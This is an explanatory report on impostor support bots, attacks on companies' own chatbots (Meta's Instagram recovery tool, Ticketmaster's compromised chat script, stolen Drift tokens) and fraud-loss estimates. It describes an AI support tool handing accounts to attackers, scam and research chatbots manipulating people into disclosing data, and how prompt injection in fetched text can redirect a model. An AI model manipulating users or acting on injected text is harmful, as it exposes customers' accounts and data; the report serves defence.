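People who complain about a company in public reveal that they use it and want help. The US Federal Trade Commission (2024) warned that scammers look for posts from upset travellers and write to them posing as airline staff. Which?'s *Travel scams* found fake customer-service accounts on X for every major airline operating in the UK. The travel trade publication TTG reported that a researcher who wrote to Wizz Air's real account got two near-identical replies from fake accounts within seconds. The speed and similarity of the replies suggest that software sent them.

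A month later, Which?'s *Zara customers targeted by fake accounts on X* reported fake accounts answering complaints to the clothing chain, many with exactly the wording the fake airline accounts had used. They apologised and said they had already escalated the problem. Such a reply is convincing because it appears in the thread where the customer complained, often before the company has answered. Customers can hear from an impostor even when the company replies promptly. In one case that AARP describes, a passenger who complained about United Airlines heard from both the real account and "Monica United Rep".

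Which? points out that companies make impostors harder to spot when they run separate accounts for support. Zara's main account is @Zara and its genuine support account is @Zara_Care, and a customer who has learned to accept the second has little reason to doubt a similar name. Companies can help by using as few accounts as possible and listing them all on their websites. The resale site Vinted goes further and keeps support inside its own platform, so a "Vinted agent" anywhere else should look suspicious to users.

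A company can also monitor replies to posts that tag it, and search for accounts that combine its name with words like "rep" or "care". Facebook groups need monitoring too. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 39 Facebook groups posing as airline support, complaint or refund helplines, and found at least one active Facebook group for 14 of Europe's 15 largest airline groups. Which?'s *Fake profiles on Facebook target holiday scam victims* found two false support profiles offering help in a genuine-looking Facebook group for Booking.com customers.

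### The LiveChat campaign

*LiveChat Abuse* (Aloia and Deomampo, 2026), written for the email-security company Cofense, describes a campaign in which impostors contacted customers without waiting for them to ask for help. They used LiveChat, a commercial product that businesses use to run chat windows with human agents or automated replies.

The campaign began with two emails. One copied PayPal's design and told the recipient that $200 was on its way, with a button to view the transaction. The other named no company and said that a pending order needed confirmation. The links led to chat pages hosted by LiveChat, a legitimate chat company, with PayPal's branding on the first page and Amazon's on the second. The pages' addresses contained LiveChat's name, not PayPal's or Amazon's, but this is less alarming than a misspelled address because real companies use outside chat suppliers.

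The PayPal page sent a message as soon as it loaded, and Aloia and Deomampo judge that it ran on AI or automated replies. From there the requests came in this order:

1. The chat directed the customer to an outside website to finish claiming the $200.
2. The website asked for the customer's PayPal login.
3. A one-time code arrived on the customer's phone. The customer entered it on the website, and the attacker kept it to get past the account's second check.
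4. A form asked for billing details "for security purposes", including the date of birth.
5. Another form asked for card details to complete the refund.
6. The website asked for a second code from the customer's phone, probably to try again to get into the account.
7. The customer returned to the chat, which gave an assurance that the refund was coming.

The Amazon page required an email address before the chat could start. A supposed employee then opened with a prompt to "Unlock your Pending Refund" and asked the customer to confirm the email address. Next the "employee" asked for a phone number, date of birth and home address, and later said that the refund was $200 but that the customer's card was "not on file". Finally, the "employee" asked for the card number, expiry date and security code, promising the "utmost confidentiality". Aloia and Deomampo do not describe a request for a one-time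 code in this version.

They conclude that a person ran the Amazon chat, because the messages contained slips such as "Ello" and stray punctuation. The evidence for both judgements is thin. A script can contain typing errors, and chat software routinely sends an opening message when it loads, so that message does not show whether a language model was behind the PayPal page. It is clearer that the PayPal chat involved little conversation and mainly passed the customer to a series of forms.

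The PayPal impostor asked for the login and code first, perhaps because the attacker had to use the code before it expired. The Amazon impostor started with details that people often give to shops and asked for the card last, when refusing would have meant giving up a refund that seemed nearly complete. Both required the customer to give a card's security code to receive money. Shops use that code to take payments, so a refund that requires it is suspicious, whatever the page looks like.

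Aloia and Deomampo give no count of victims, but a company can still learn from the method they describe. It could log every customer enquiry about a refund it never issued, since a cluster of them may be the first sign of a campaign. It could ask chat suppliers how they check that someone opening an account in a brand's name represents the brand, and whom to contact about an impostor. It should also tell customers where to find its genuine chat and avoid moving it.

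### Calls in a bank's name

Automated voices have posed as bank and support staff for years. A British site called OTP.Agency rented out a calling bot that tricked people into giving up one-time codes. Infosecurity Magazine's *British Vishing-as-a-Service Trio Sentenced* reports that the service was used to target about 12,500 people with more than 65,000 calls between September 2019 and March 2021. Customers could pay more for text-to-speech to personalise the calls, and investigators found scripts for impersonating BT, Sky, Visa and others. The service helped criminals get past the code checks of banks including HSBC, Monzo and Lloyds, according to Finextra's *Fraudsters plead guilty to operating OTP scam site*.

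A later tool, JokerOTP, worked in much the same way. The bot told the person who answered that criminals were trying to get into their account, then asked for the one-time code. The Record's *Dutch police arrest 21-year-old for alleged involvement in JokerOTP password stealer* reports that police counted more than 28,000 uses in 13 countries over two years and put the thefts at $10 million or more. That averages about $350 per use, presumably including many calls that failed.

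This story convinces people because much of it is true. A criminal is trying to log in, and the code on the customer's phone does come from the bank. The caller's number may also look like the bank's. In July 2026, ERSOU's *Phone spoofing fraudster jailed over bank scam totalling almost £300,000* (2026) reported the jailing of a man who had used a service called iSpoof to mimic banks' phone numbers. Phone networks and banks have ways to authenticate calls, which is part of the wider problem of proving a company's identity.

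Criminals who don't know where people bank tend to impersonate the biggest names, which used to give smaller banks some protection, but that may be changing. In an article carried by WTOP, Uri Rivner, who runs a company that sells fraud-prevention software, described a day in mid-February 2026 when impersonation attacks on the banks he was tracking rose by 1,700%. Half of the targeted banks had less than $3 billion in assets. Callers posing as one of them said they needed sensitive information to move customers to the bank's new website, and the bank was in fact changing its website.

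A rise of 1,700% means 18 times the usual level, but Rivner did not give the usual level, so it could be 18 calls or 18,000. He inferred from the number and timing of the calls that AI bots placed many of them at once. The detail about the website is more useful to a bank, because any change it announces gives impostors a plausible reason to call. The announcement itself should therefore list what staff will not ask for. The text message that carries a one-time code should also state what the code will approve. A customer who reads "approve a login on a new phone" while the caller tells her she is blocking one may notice the contradiction.

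### How much runs without a person

Most of the well-documented cases still involve a human operator. People answered Rivlin, Hannon and the Which? researcher who rang the false Three numbers, and a person probably ran the Amazon chat. Impostors are known to automate narrower jobs, such as replying to complaints on X or collecting a single code by phone.

The voice agent in ATHR, a criminal platform described in Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), comes closer to a fully automated spoofed bot. Criminals using ATHR email a false security alert containing a phone number, and either a person or an AI agent answers when the recipient calls. The AI agent describes suspicious activity, starts a fake account recovery and asks for a six-digit code. Abnormal AI, which sells protection against such emails, saw a dashboard with 243 interactions, but that figure does not separate AI calls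 from human ones or show how many people lost anything. Given these findings, companies could consider leaving phone numbers out of security alerts and sending customers to the app instead.

The best chat example is in Malwarebytes' *Scammers use fake "Gemini" AI chatbot to sell fake "Google Coin"* (2026), which examined a bot that posed as Google's AI assistant and told visitors that $395 of a non-existent currency would become $2,755. The bot answered individual questions and stayed in character, but it passed harder questions to an unnamed "manager" and refused to name a registered company or a regulator. Banks have begun to warn customers about automated fake support chats, as in Pinnacle Bank's *Fake Chatbot Scams*, but the victim in that warning, "Maria", is an illustrative example.

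Automation may be more common than these cases suggest. Victims report what a caller wanted more reliably than whether the caller was a person or a machine, and a good synthetic voice may pass for a person. Running an automated conversation also no longer takes much skill, so the shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that automation is rare.

### What people tell a chatbot that is built to ask

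Whether a fully automated impostor would succeed depends partly on what people will tell a machine. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They recruited 502 people online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four kinds of behaviour. Benign bots only chatted, and direct bots openly asked for personal information. A third kind gave useful help before asking, and reciprocal bots also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants chose their own topics and did not learn the study's full purpose until the end.

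More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three data-seeking bots disclosed personal data, and over 80% responded to every request. The researchers also showed people a form that asked for personal data in return for a more personalised chat, but only 24% disclosed anything and 6% filled in everything.

All three data-seeking bots collected far more data than the benign bot, but the benign bot rarely asked for any, so the differences among the three matter more. The direct and helpful bots collected the most, and participants showed discomfort in about a third of chats with the direct bot and a fifth of chats with the helpful one. The reciprocal bot collected less, but no participant reported discomfort with it, and people trusted it as much as they trusted the benign bot.

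People who felt uneasy often lied. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of self-reports against details participants had given the recruitment site, and 57 of the 61 they could verify were accurate. Among 40 people with confirmed false details, 33 had talked to the direct or the helpful bot and only four to the reciprocal one. A smaller number of true answers may well be more useful to a thief than a longer list of invented ones.

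The experiment gives only indirect evidence of what a spoofed bank bot would obtain. The chats carried no company's name, and people most often gave their age, hobbies and country, which would not let an impostor into an account. Participants also knew that they were in a study, although their many false answers suggest that they did not treat it as entirely safe. However, the largest of the three models obtained the most data, and models have improved greatly since then, so a newer one might obtain more. A company's name might lead people to disclose more or make them more careful, since the results on brand trust conflict.

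The experiment's most useful finding for a company is that people answered the same kind of request far less often in the form than in conversation. The comparison is imperfect because people saw the form before the bot had helped them, but it suggests that a chat lowers people's guard. A company could therefore keep requests for secrets out of the chat and make them on a separate screen in its app that states their purpose. Ruth's bank has her type one-time codes into the chat, so it would have to change that practice before it could truthfully tell her that any chat asking for a code is a fake.

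## Protecting the company's own bot from attack and misuse

If Ruth's bank moves one-time codes out of the chat, she has a better chance of recognising a spoofed bot. The change does not protect her if an attacker gets into her account by asking the real bot for access, which is how thousands of people may have lost control of their Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026.

### The Instagram account recovery breach

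Meta, which owns Instagram, ran an AI-assisted support tool for people who could not get into their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, gives the fullest official description of what went wrong. The tool could email people a password-reset link. Meta's system should first have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but a bug caused it to send links to unconnected addresses as well. An outsider who received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the account had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone.

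The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give Meta's total as 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. They date the breach to 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it on 31 May.

The total is an upper bound on the number of stolen accounts. Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication that had a password reset through the tool and that an outsider had probably entered, but it warned that some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. The total leaves out accounts where two-factor authentication stopped the attacker from logging in, though some of their owners may have found that their old password no longer worked. Meta did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at, but they had access to private messages, phone numbers, dates of birth and linked accounts.

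The start and end of the period are both uncertain. Meta disabled the tool on 31 May and cancelled the links it had sent through the faulty route. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes users who reported losing their accounts on the Tuesday, a day after a Meta spokesman had said the problem was fixed. Some of them may have noticed late. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relays Telegram messages in which hackers said the flaw was several months old. Such boasts are weak evidence, but Meta has not explained how it arrived at its start date of 17 April.

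Some attackers wanted attention and others wanted money. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official, although Meta disputes that the White House account was hijacked this way. Hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames worth more than half a million dollars to collectors.

Account owners were exposed whether or not they used the bot, and they could protect themselves only by turning on two-factor authentication beforehand. Trust is usually described as a person's decision to become vulnerable to another party, but here Meta made that decision for its users when it gave the bot power over their accounts.

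### A persuaded bot or a broken check

Most press coverage described the chatbot as gullible. The story broke with 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes hackers who repeatedly "tricked" the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher, told KrebsOnSecurity that such bots, like human support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion. But Meta wrote that "the tool itself worked properly" and blamed a bug in a separate code path, another part of the software that the tool relied on.

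If the bot was too easy to persuade, Meta should train it to be more suspicious, give it stricter instructions and screen what people type. If a separate check failed, Meta should repair that check. A more suspicious bot would not solve the problem in that case, because an ordinary web form with a box for the email address would have sent the same links.

Meta's explanation fits the evidence better. The request in the hackers' video was short and polite, with no trick in it. A real owner who had lost access to an old mailbox would type much the same thing, so no model could have distinguished the two from the conversation alone. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the attack hardly counted as manipulating the model. He objected that Meta had connected a chatbot to a recovery process that it could rush through from beginning to end.

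The complaint that the bot had too much power also applies to Meta's version, since a tool can work as intended and still have too much power. Meta also wrote its explanation for a legal notice, where it had reason to choose its words carefully, and its account differs from others. Meta describes a reset link that went to the wrong address, while KrebsOnSecurity describes a video in which the bot attached a new address to the account and sent a code there. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*, TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received a code. If the bot could also attach addresses, checking only reset links would leave a second way in. Meta has promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms, which would cover that possibility if the review is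 thorough.

The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the person's identity. One may have, but criminals also talk human agents into handing over accounts. The clearer difference is scale, since an agent who is deceived gives away one account, while the fault in Meta's system put every account without two-factor authentication at risk at once.

### An altered chat script on Ticketmaster's payment page

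Meta's bot was deceived, whereas the bot on Ticketmaster's websites in 2018 was compromised. The *Penalty Notice* (2020) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the details. Ticketmaster had bought the bot, which matched customers' questions to help articles, from a supplier called Inbenta. The bot ran as a script, code that the customer's browser downloaded from Inbenta's server when a page loaded. Ticketmaster put the script on several pages, including the payment page.

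An attacker got into Inbenta's server and added code that copied whatever people typed into the page and sent it away. On the payment page, it copied names, card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. The script ran by default on some pages, so customers could have their card details stolen without opening the chat.

The breach lasted from February to 23 June 2018. Ticketmaster notified 9.4 million people in the European Economic Area, including 1.5 million in the UK, that they might be affected. It wrote to everyone who had bought or tried to buy a ticket during that period, so the figure is a poor measure of how many cards the attacker stole. Barclays put the number of compromised cards at around 60,000, and the bank Monzo replaced 6,000.

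Banks and customers noticed the problem long before Ticketmaster did. In early April about 50 Monzo customers reported fraud. One had mistyped a card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, so the payment failed. A few days later someone tried to use the same card with the same wrong date. In May a Twitter user warned that a file from Inbenta contained an "infected line", and Ticketmaster replied that this was "not a virus" but the help widget. The user answered that the extra line was sending information to an outside website. Investigators then scanned 117 terabytes of data and found nothing, probably because the script had never been stored on Ticketmaster's systems. Ticketmaster took about nine weeks from Monzo's warning to put a payment through its own page and watch where the data went.

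The companies blamed each other. Inbenta's chief executive said the script was not built for a payment page and that Inbenta would have advised against using it there. Ticketmaster pointed to a contract that required the software to be free of malware, and to assurances from Inbenta that turned out to be wrong. The ICO accepted that Inbenta probably knew where the bot would run, but held Ticketmaster responsible for protecting its own payment page and fined it. Articles had warned for years about putting other companies' scripts on payment pages.

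### Access tokens stolen from Drift

In 2025 an attacker accessed companies' records through Drift, a chat product that businesses put on their websites, without changing what the bot told visitors. Drift's owner, Salesloft, connects it to the businesses' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The connection depends on access tokens, strings of characters that let one program into another without a password. Unless the company sets further limits, anyone who holds a token can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it.

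Salesloft's *Trust Center* page summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store their code, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The attacker then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for its customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

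One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift to let website visitors get in touch. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on 12 August, spent hours exploring them on 14 August, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the same text, found 104 access tokens for its own services, and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Customers who had pasted a password or token into a support request were exposed whether or not they had ever used the chat window.

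Stolen support cases also help impostors. Cloudflare suspected that the attacker would target the affected companies' customers, and a caller who can quote a customer's own complaint will sound very much like the company.

The original cause of the breach is only partly known. In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account, or why it kept the tokens in that cloud environment. In its finished investigation, Mandiant found that the attacker used GitHub personal access tokens, which Salesloft has since abolished, but Salesloft does not explain in its summary how the attacker got them.

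### How hostile text can misdirect a language model

Clever wording can also work, though none of these attacks depended on it. A language model receives one long text containing the company's instructions, the customer's messages and whatever the software has fetched to help with the answer, such as a help page or an order record. Developers train models to give the company's instructions more weight, but the model still produces its reply from the whole text, so words that arrive as information can act as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

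The hostile text can come from the person in the chat or from something the bot reads while doing its job, such as a product review, an attached document or an earlier complaint. In the second case, the person in the chat may be an innocent customer, and the bot might send her details elsewhere. Ordinary lying is a separate problem because it doesn't involve injected instructions. A model that resisted every injection could still believe the man who tells Ruth's bank that he has lost his phone.

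Training and filters make these attacks less likely to succeed, but a rare failure still matters when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the model to wrongly agree to a request. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company can lock an account after a few failures, but an attacker can instead try 1,000 different accounts once each.

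In ordinary code, a correct check that compares an email address with the one on file refuses every wrong address. A faulty check may fail every time, as Meta's seems to have done. A tester can therefore catch it with one wrong address, whereas a model's rare mistake may not show up in hundreds of tests.

### Listing what the bot can change

Protection should start with a list of everything the bot can read or change. For each power, the list should record the worst outcome, such as a stranger taking over an account through a password reset. Companies often describe a bot by its purpose instead ("helps customers who are locked out"). The list should also include everything the supplier's software can reach. Ticketmaster's bot could only suggest help articles, but its script could read the whole payment page, and Ticketmaster could not show that it had formally assessed that risk.

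For Ruth's bank, the list might look like this:

| What the bot does | Proof required | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a fee | None | None |
| Shows a balance | Login to the app | Record of the request |
| Unblocks a card | Login, plus approval on a separate screen in the app | Message to the customer |
| Changes a phone number or email address | Login, plus approval on a device the bank already knows | Alert to the old contact details, and a wait if the old device is missing |
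| Pays someone new | Login, plus approval of the name and amount | Alert, and a wait for large sums |

A company can then remove powers it cannot protect. A bot that explains how to recover an account and opens the recovery page is less impressive than one that does the whole job, but it cannot give an attacker access to the account. Meta could have prevented its breach by limiting the tool to that role until someone had tested the check behind it. Drift's customers could have asked why a chat window needed access to years of support cases. A chat product that passes on visitors' enquiries probably needs to add records, but seldom needs to read thousands of them.

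### Checking identity outside the model

Ordinary code, not the model, should authenticate customers. When Ruth asks for her balance, the code should take her account number from her login. If the model supplies the number, someone may manipulate the model into supplying another customer's. The code should also check, independently of the model, that Ruth has approved a change. A system that relies on the model to report "customer verified" still leaves authentication to the model, even if the rest is well built.

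With this design, a hostile message can make the bot rude or wrong, but it cannot open another customer's account. The same rule applies to the data the bot reads. If the code fetches only Ruth's records for Ruth's chat, the model has no other customer's data to reveal.

Account recovery is harder because the person asking cannot log in. The company has to rely on something it knew before the request, such as an email address or a device already on file. A code sent to an address the person has just supplied proves only that they can read mail there. Checking the address against the account would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, if Meta's description of them is right. It would not have protected Ticketmaster's customers, who typed their details into the right page.

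The bot should require stronger proof of identity for riskier requests. A date of birth is weak proof because it was among the details within reach in the stolen Instagram accounts, and criminals can buy it elsewhere. One-time codes are better. Hackers told KrebsOnSecurity that their method failed on accounts with any kind of second check, which probably includes codes sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers. But people type codes into spoofed bots, as Ruth did. A passkey avoids this problem because it is a credential stored on the customer's device that works only with the genuine site or app, so the customer has nothing to type into a fake.

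Meta's breach also shows the weakness of making stronger protection optional. If a bank makes a second check optional, many customers will never turn it on, and attackers will look for those customers. It would be better to require the check for changes to contact details, whatever the customer has chosen for everyday logins.

### Alerts and delays

When someone changes the phone number or email address on an account, the company should immediately alert the old one and any other contact details on file, and include a simple way to cancel the change. If an attacker made the change, an alert sent only to the new address won't reach the account's owner. Alerts to the old addresses would not have prevented the first Instagram takeovers, but they could have brought complaints to Meta in April instead of at the end of May, if someone at Meta was reading them. According to 404 Media, people who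 had lost their accounts said they had no way to reach a human.

Alerts don't protect an account if nobody reads them in time. The Obama White House account was dormant, and a customer on a long flight may see a message ten hours late. Delaying a change of phone number gives the owner time to object. The company might keep the old number in force for 24 hours, or at first accept the new one for enquiries but not for payments.

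Delays annoy honest customers, who make most changes of phone number. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 such changes a week and five are fraudulent. Making everyone wait a day inconveniences 995 people to protect five. If 900 customers can approve the change on a device the bank already knows, the bank can let those changes through at once and delay only the other 100. Nearly all the fraudsters will be among the 100, unless they have also stolen a device or tricked the owner into approving the change, so the bank gets almost the same protection with about a tenth of the inconvenience. Customers who really have lost all their devices will still wait, and checking an identity document at a branch or with a trained agent may be the kindest way to shorten that wait.

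Alerts and delays on account changes would not have helped in the other two breaches, because the Ticketmaster attacker changed nothing in any account and the Drift attacker used tokens that already worked.

### Restricting suppliers' scripts and tokens

The Ticketmaster breach had an easy remedy, which was to leave the bot off the payment page. The ICO noted that taking a payment does not require a chat bot, and after the breach Ticketmaster removed every outside script from that page except one from Google. A shop that loses customers at the checkout may still want to offer help there. It could use a plain link that opens the chat on another page, or one of these protections:

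- An isolated frame displays the chat inside the payment page but keeps its code from reading the rest of the page.
- Subresource integrity makes the browser compare the script with a fingerprint of the approved version and reject a script that does not match.
- A content security policy lists the places from which a page may load code and to which it may send data. A tight list would probably have stopped the altered script from sending card numbers to an unknown site.

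Ticketmaster objected that fingerprints were impractical because each change to Inbenta's code would need a new one. That does add work, but the ICO found that Ticketmaster did not know how often the code changed, so it could not have judged how much. A fingerprint is also meant to break the chat when a supplier changes the code without notice, because someone should check the new version before customers use it.

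Contracts and certificates are weaker protection. Inbenta had promised that its software would be free of malware, and it held a security certificate. Ticketmaster had vetted Inbenta in 2013 and did not finish vetting it again until the breach was under way.

The company should give each supplier's token the narrowest access that lets the product work, replace tokens regularly and cancel unused ones. After its breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside services every week. This limits how long a stolen token works, but an attacker who steals a new one still has days to use it. Cloudflare's attacker took only five days between first logging in and stealing data.

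Accepting Drift's token only from Drift's own internet addresses would have done more. According to Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published set of addresses. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's records from addresses outside that set, so this rule would have refused the first login. It might not have stopped an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's own cloud, which is a reason to also limit what the token can read.

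Companies can also reduce the amount of sensitive data they store. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote software to find tokens in its support cases. Similar software could scan each message as it arrives, remove anything that looks like a password or card number, and tell the customer to replace that password or card.

### Logs and tests

The company should record every change the bot makes, including the account, the old and new values, the proof the customer gave and the result of each check. A chat transcript is not enough, since the Instagram conversations may have looked ordinary. A useful alarm for Meta would have counted reset links sent to addresses not on the account. That number is zero when the system is working, so even one case should prompt a phone call to an engineer.

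Alarms for stolen tokens should detect exploration as well as theft. An alarm during the attacker's hours of counting and probing on 14 August would have given Cloudflare three days to respond, compared with three minutes for an alarm when the attacker copied the support cases.

Before launch, testers should make each risky request as someone who isn't entitled to it, such as asking to recover an account with an address that does not match or asking for another customer's balance. They should also plant hostile text in a test copy of a help page. They should run the tests that depend on wording many times, and rerun every test after any change to the model, its instructions or the code behind it. Testing with a mismatched address would very likely have exposed Meta's bug before any customer lost an account.

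Pages with outside scripts need a different test. The company should regularly make a payment with a test card and watch where the browser sends the data, a check Ticketmaster took nine weeks to start. It could also copy the accident that helped Monzo by entering a card number with a wrong expiry date that it has used nowhere else. If that combination later turns up in an attempted purchase, the page is leaking card data.

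Outsiders will sometimes find a security problem first, so the company should publish an address for security reports and have someone who can tell a serious report from a complaint about the help widget. That person also needs the authority to disable one of the bot's functions without waiting for proof. For example, the bot could stop resetting passwords but keep explaining refund rules, which would do little harm if the report turned out to be wrong.

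## Estimating the losses from fraud data

A company deciding which of these protections to pay for will want to know how much money people lose to fake support services. Official figures show large losses to fraud by people posing as businesses and banks. None of these figures separates bots from human impostors, so any national figure for losses to fake support bots rests on assumptions.

### Official figures for 2025

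In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps fraud reports in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. The reports come directly from the public and from nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies, companies and consumer groups, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FBI runs a separate website for internet crime complaints, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists each complaint under a single crime type.

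The British figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (UK Finance, 2026), for which 35 banks and payment firms sent the trade body counts of fraud on their customers' accounts. *Avoid banking scams in the age of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports totals from SABRIC, a similar body for South Africa's banking industry. The averages in this table are losses divided by cases.

| Source | What it counts | Cases | Losses | Loss per case |
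|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Impostors of every kind, including fake businesses and government bodies | Over 1 million reports | $3.5 billion | Median $700 |
| FBI | Anyone posing as technical or customer support | 47,794 complaints | $2.13 billion | Average $44,700 |
| UK Finance | Payments victims made to someone posing as the police or their bank | 6,016 accounts | £55.5 million | Average £9,200 |
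| UK Finance | Payments victims made to someone posing as another organisation, such as a utility or phone company | 18,435 accounts | £36.9 million | Average £2,000 |
| SABRIC | Digital banking crime of all kinds | Over 110,000 incidents | R2.4 billion | Average R22,000 |

The FTC also has a narrower category for people posing as businesses. Reported losses in that category rose from $866 million in 2024 to nearly $1 billion in 2025, and people posing as banks took the most.

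Quartz (2026) reports the FTC's median of $700 and says that about four in five people who reported an impostor lost nothing. The remaining 200,000 or so lost $3.5 billion, an average of about $17,500 each, or 25 times the median. A fairly small number of people must therefore have lost very large sums. A company would badly underestimate its total exposure if it budgeted with the median, and would mislead customers about the usual loss if it told them the average.

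Fraud figures with the same category name may not be comparable. For 2024, the FTC reports $159 million in losses to tech support scams among people aged 60 and over, while the FBI reports $982 million, about six times as much. People who lose their savings may be more likely to go to the FBI, and the two agencies may also categorize the same complaint differently. Adding the agencies' totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's Sentinel database includes complaints from the FBI's website.

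The British impersonation figures cover only payments that victims made themselves. If a spoofed bot persuades Ruth to move her savings to a "safe" account, her bank reports bank impersonation. If she types her password and code into the chat and the impostor makes the transfer, the bank reports remote banking fraud, a category with £104.4 million in losses. If the impostor uses her card details in an online shop, the bank reports remote purchase fraud, a category with nearly 3.2 million cases. British customers therefore lose much more to fake banks than the £55.5 million recorded for police and bank impersonation.

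The sources also disagree about how criminals reach people, though their figures cover fraud in general. In 2025, text messages were the contact method mentioned most often in reports to the FTC, while social media accounted for the largest losses, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Email had been the most common method a year earlier. The Better Business Bureau, a network of US non-profits that takes scam reports, lists phone calls, email and text messages as the leading methods, and gives a median loss of $93 across all scams (BBB, 2026). In the UK, 66% of authorised payment fraud cases began online. The 17% that began by phone or text accounted for 28% of the money lost, because impersonation scams tend to start that way and cost more, according to UK Finance.

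### What reports and bank returns leave out

Many fraud victims never report it to anyone official. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024-2025* (2025) cites research in which only 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a reporting rate of 14%, from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Using the lower rate instead of the higher one roughly triples an estimate of total losses.

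People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. It explains that the range is wide because little is known about how much fraud goes unreported, particularly when the losses are large.

A few large losses can make the share of victims who report fraud very different from the share of money they report. Suppose 95 victims lost $100 each and five lost $50,000 each. If four of the first group and three of the second report, only 7% of victims have reported, but they account for 58% of the money lost. Dividing the reported total by 7% would give an estimate more than eight times the actual loss.

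Bank returns avoid part of this problem. UK banks must refund many victims of authorised payment fraud, so customers have a reason to report it, and UK Finance checks each firm's figures against its earlier ones. But the returns leave out failed attempts and cases that customers never noticed, and the list of contributing firms does not include the payments app Revolut. UK Finance also counts accounts, so a person with two defrauded accounts is counted twice.

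Its data on where scams begin are weaker, because they depend on what the victim remembers. Cases whose origin banks could not establish made up 4% of the money lost in 2022 and 24% in 2025.

A survey that asks a random sample of the public whether they lost money can include people who complained to no one, but it measures rare, huge losses poorly. If one adult in 10,000 loses more than $100,000 in a year, a survey of 5,000 people will probably include none of them, or include one and make the national total look far too high.

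### Whether any of them counts bots

None of these sources publishes a figure for bots. The phone call category includes victims who spoke to a synthetic voice as well as those who spoke to a person, and the British data includes fake chat windows under "online."

The FBI's data come closest to measuring these losses. In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints as "AI Related", and it applied the label to 574 of the tech and customer support complaints, with losses of $19.5 million. That is 1.2% of the complaints in the category and 0.9% of the losses, but these percentages are neither the bots' share nor a minimum for it.

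The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence. The label could cover a victim who found a false helpline in an AI-written search summary and then spoke to a human criminal, or one who suspected a faked video. It would not cover someone who typed a code into a convincing chat window and never thought about what was on the other end. The FBI notes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved. The bots' share of losses therefore cannot be calculated from these data, and the label could overstate or understate it.

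### A worked estimate

It is still possible to work out how much the answer depends on what one assumes. The FBI's $2.13 billion is the best starting point, since its definition is the closest to a fake support service. The calculation is:

loss to bots = reported loss ÷ reporting rate × bots' share

Only the reported loss is a published figure. The rest are assumptions:

- **Reporting rate (assumed):** the share of lost money that victims report to the FBI. The calculation uses 4.8% and 14%, although those rates were measured for victims and not for money, and 50% in case most people with large losses complain.
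- **Bots' share (assumed):** the share of the money lost in scams where a chat bot or an automated voice did most of the talking. No data support any value. The low case is 0.5% for chat and 0.5% for voice, the middle case 3% and 7%, and the high case 10% and 20%. Voice gets the larger share because the best-documented automated services, such as OTP.Agency, made phone calls.
- **Unreported losses (assumed):** bots have the same share of the losses that victims don't report. This could easily be wrong, since automation suits small thefts from many people, who may not bother to complain.

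| Reporting rate | Estimated total loss | Bots' share 1% | Bots' share 10% | Bots' share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.3 billion | $43 million | $427 million | $1.3 billion |
| 14% | $15.2 billion | $152 million | $1.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 4.8% | $44.5 billion | $445 million | $4.4 billion | $13.3 billion |

The largest estimate is more than 300 times the smallest. The reporting rate accounts for a factor of about 10 and the bots' share for a factor of 30, so better evidence on how often bots are involved would narrow the range more than another study of underreporting. The bottom row is probably too high, because the average complaint in this category involves $44,700, and people who lose that much seem more likely to report it than typical victims of mass-market fraud.

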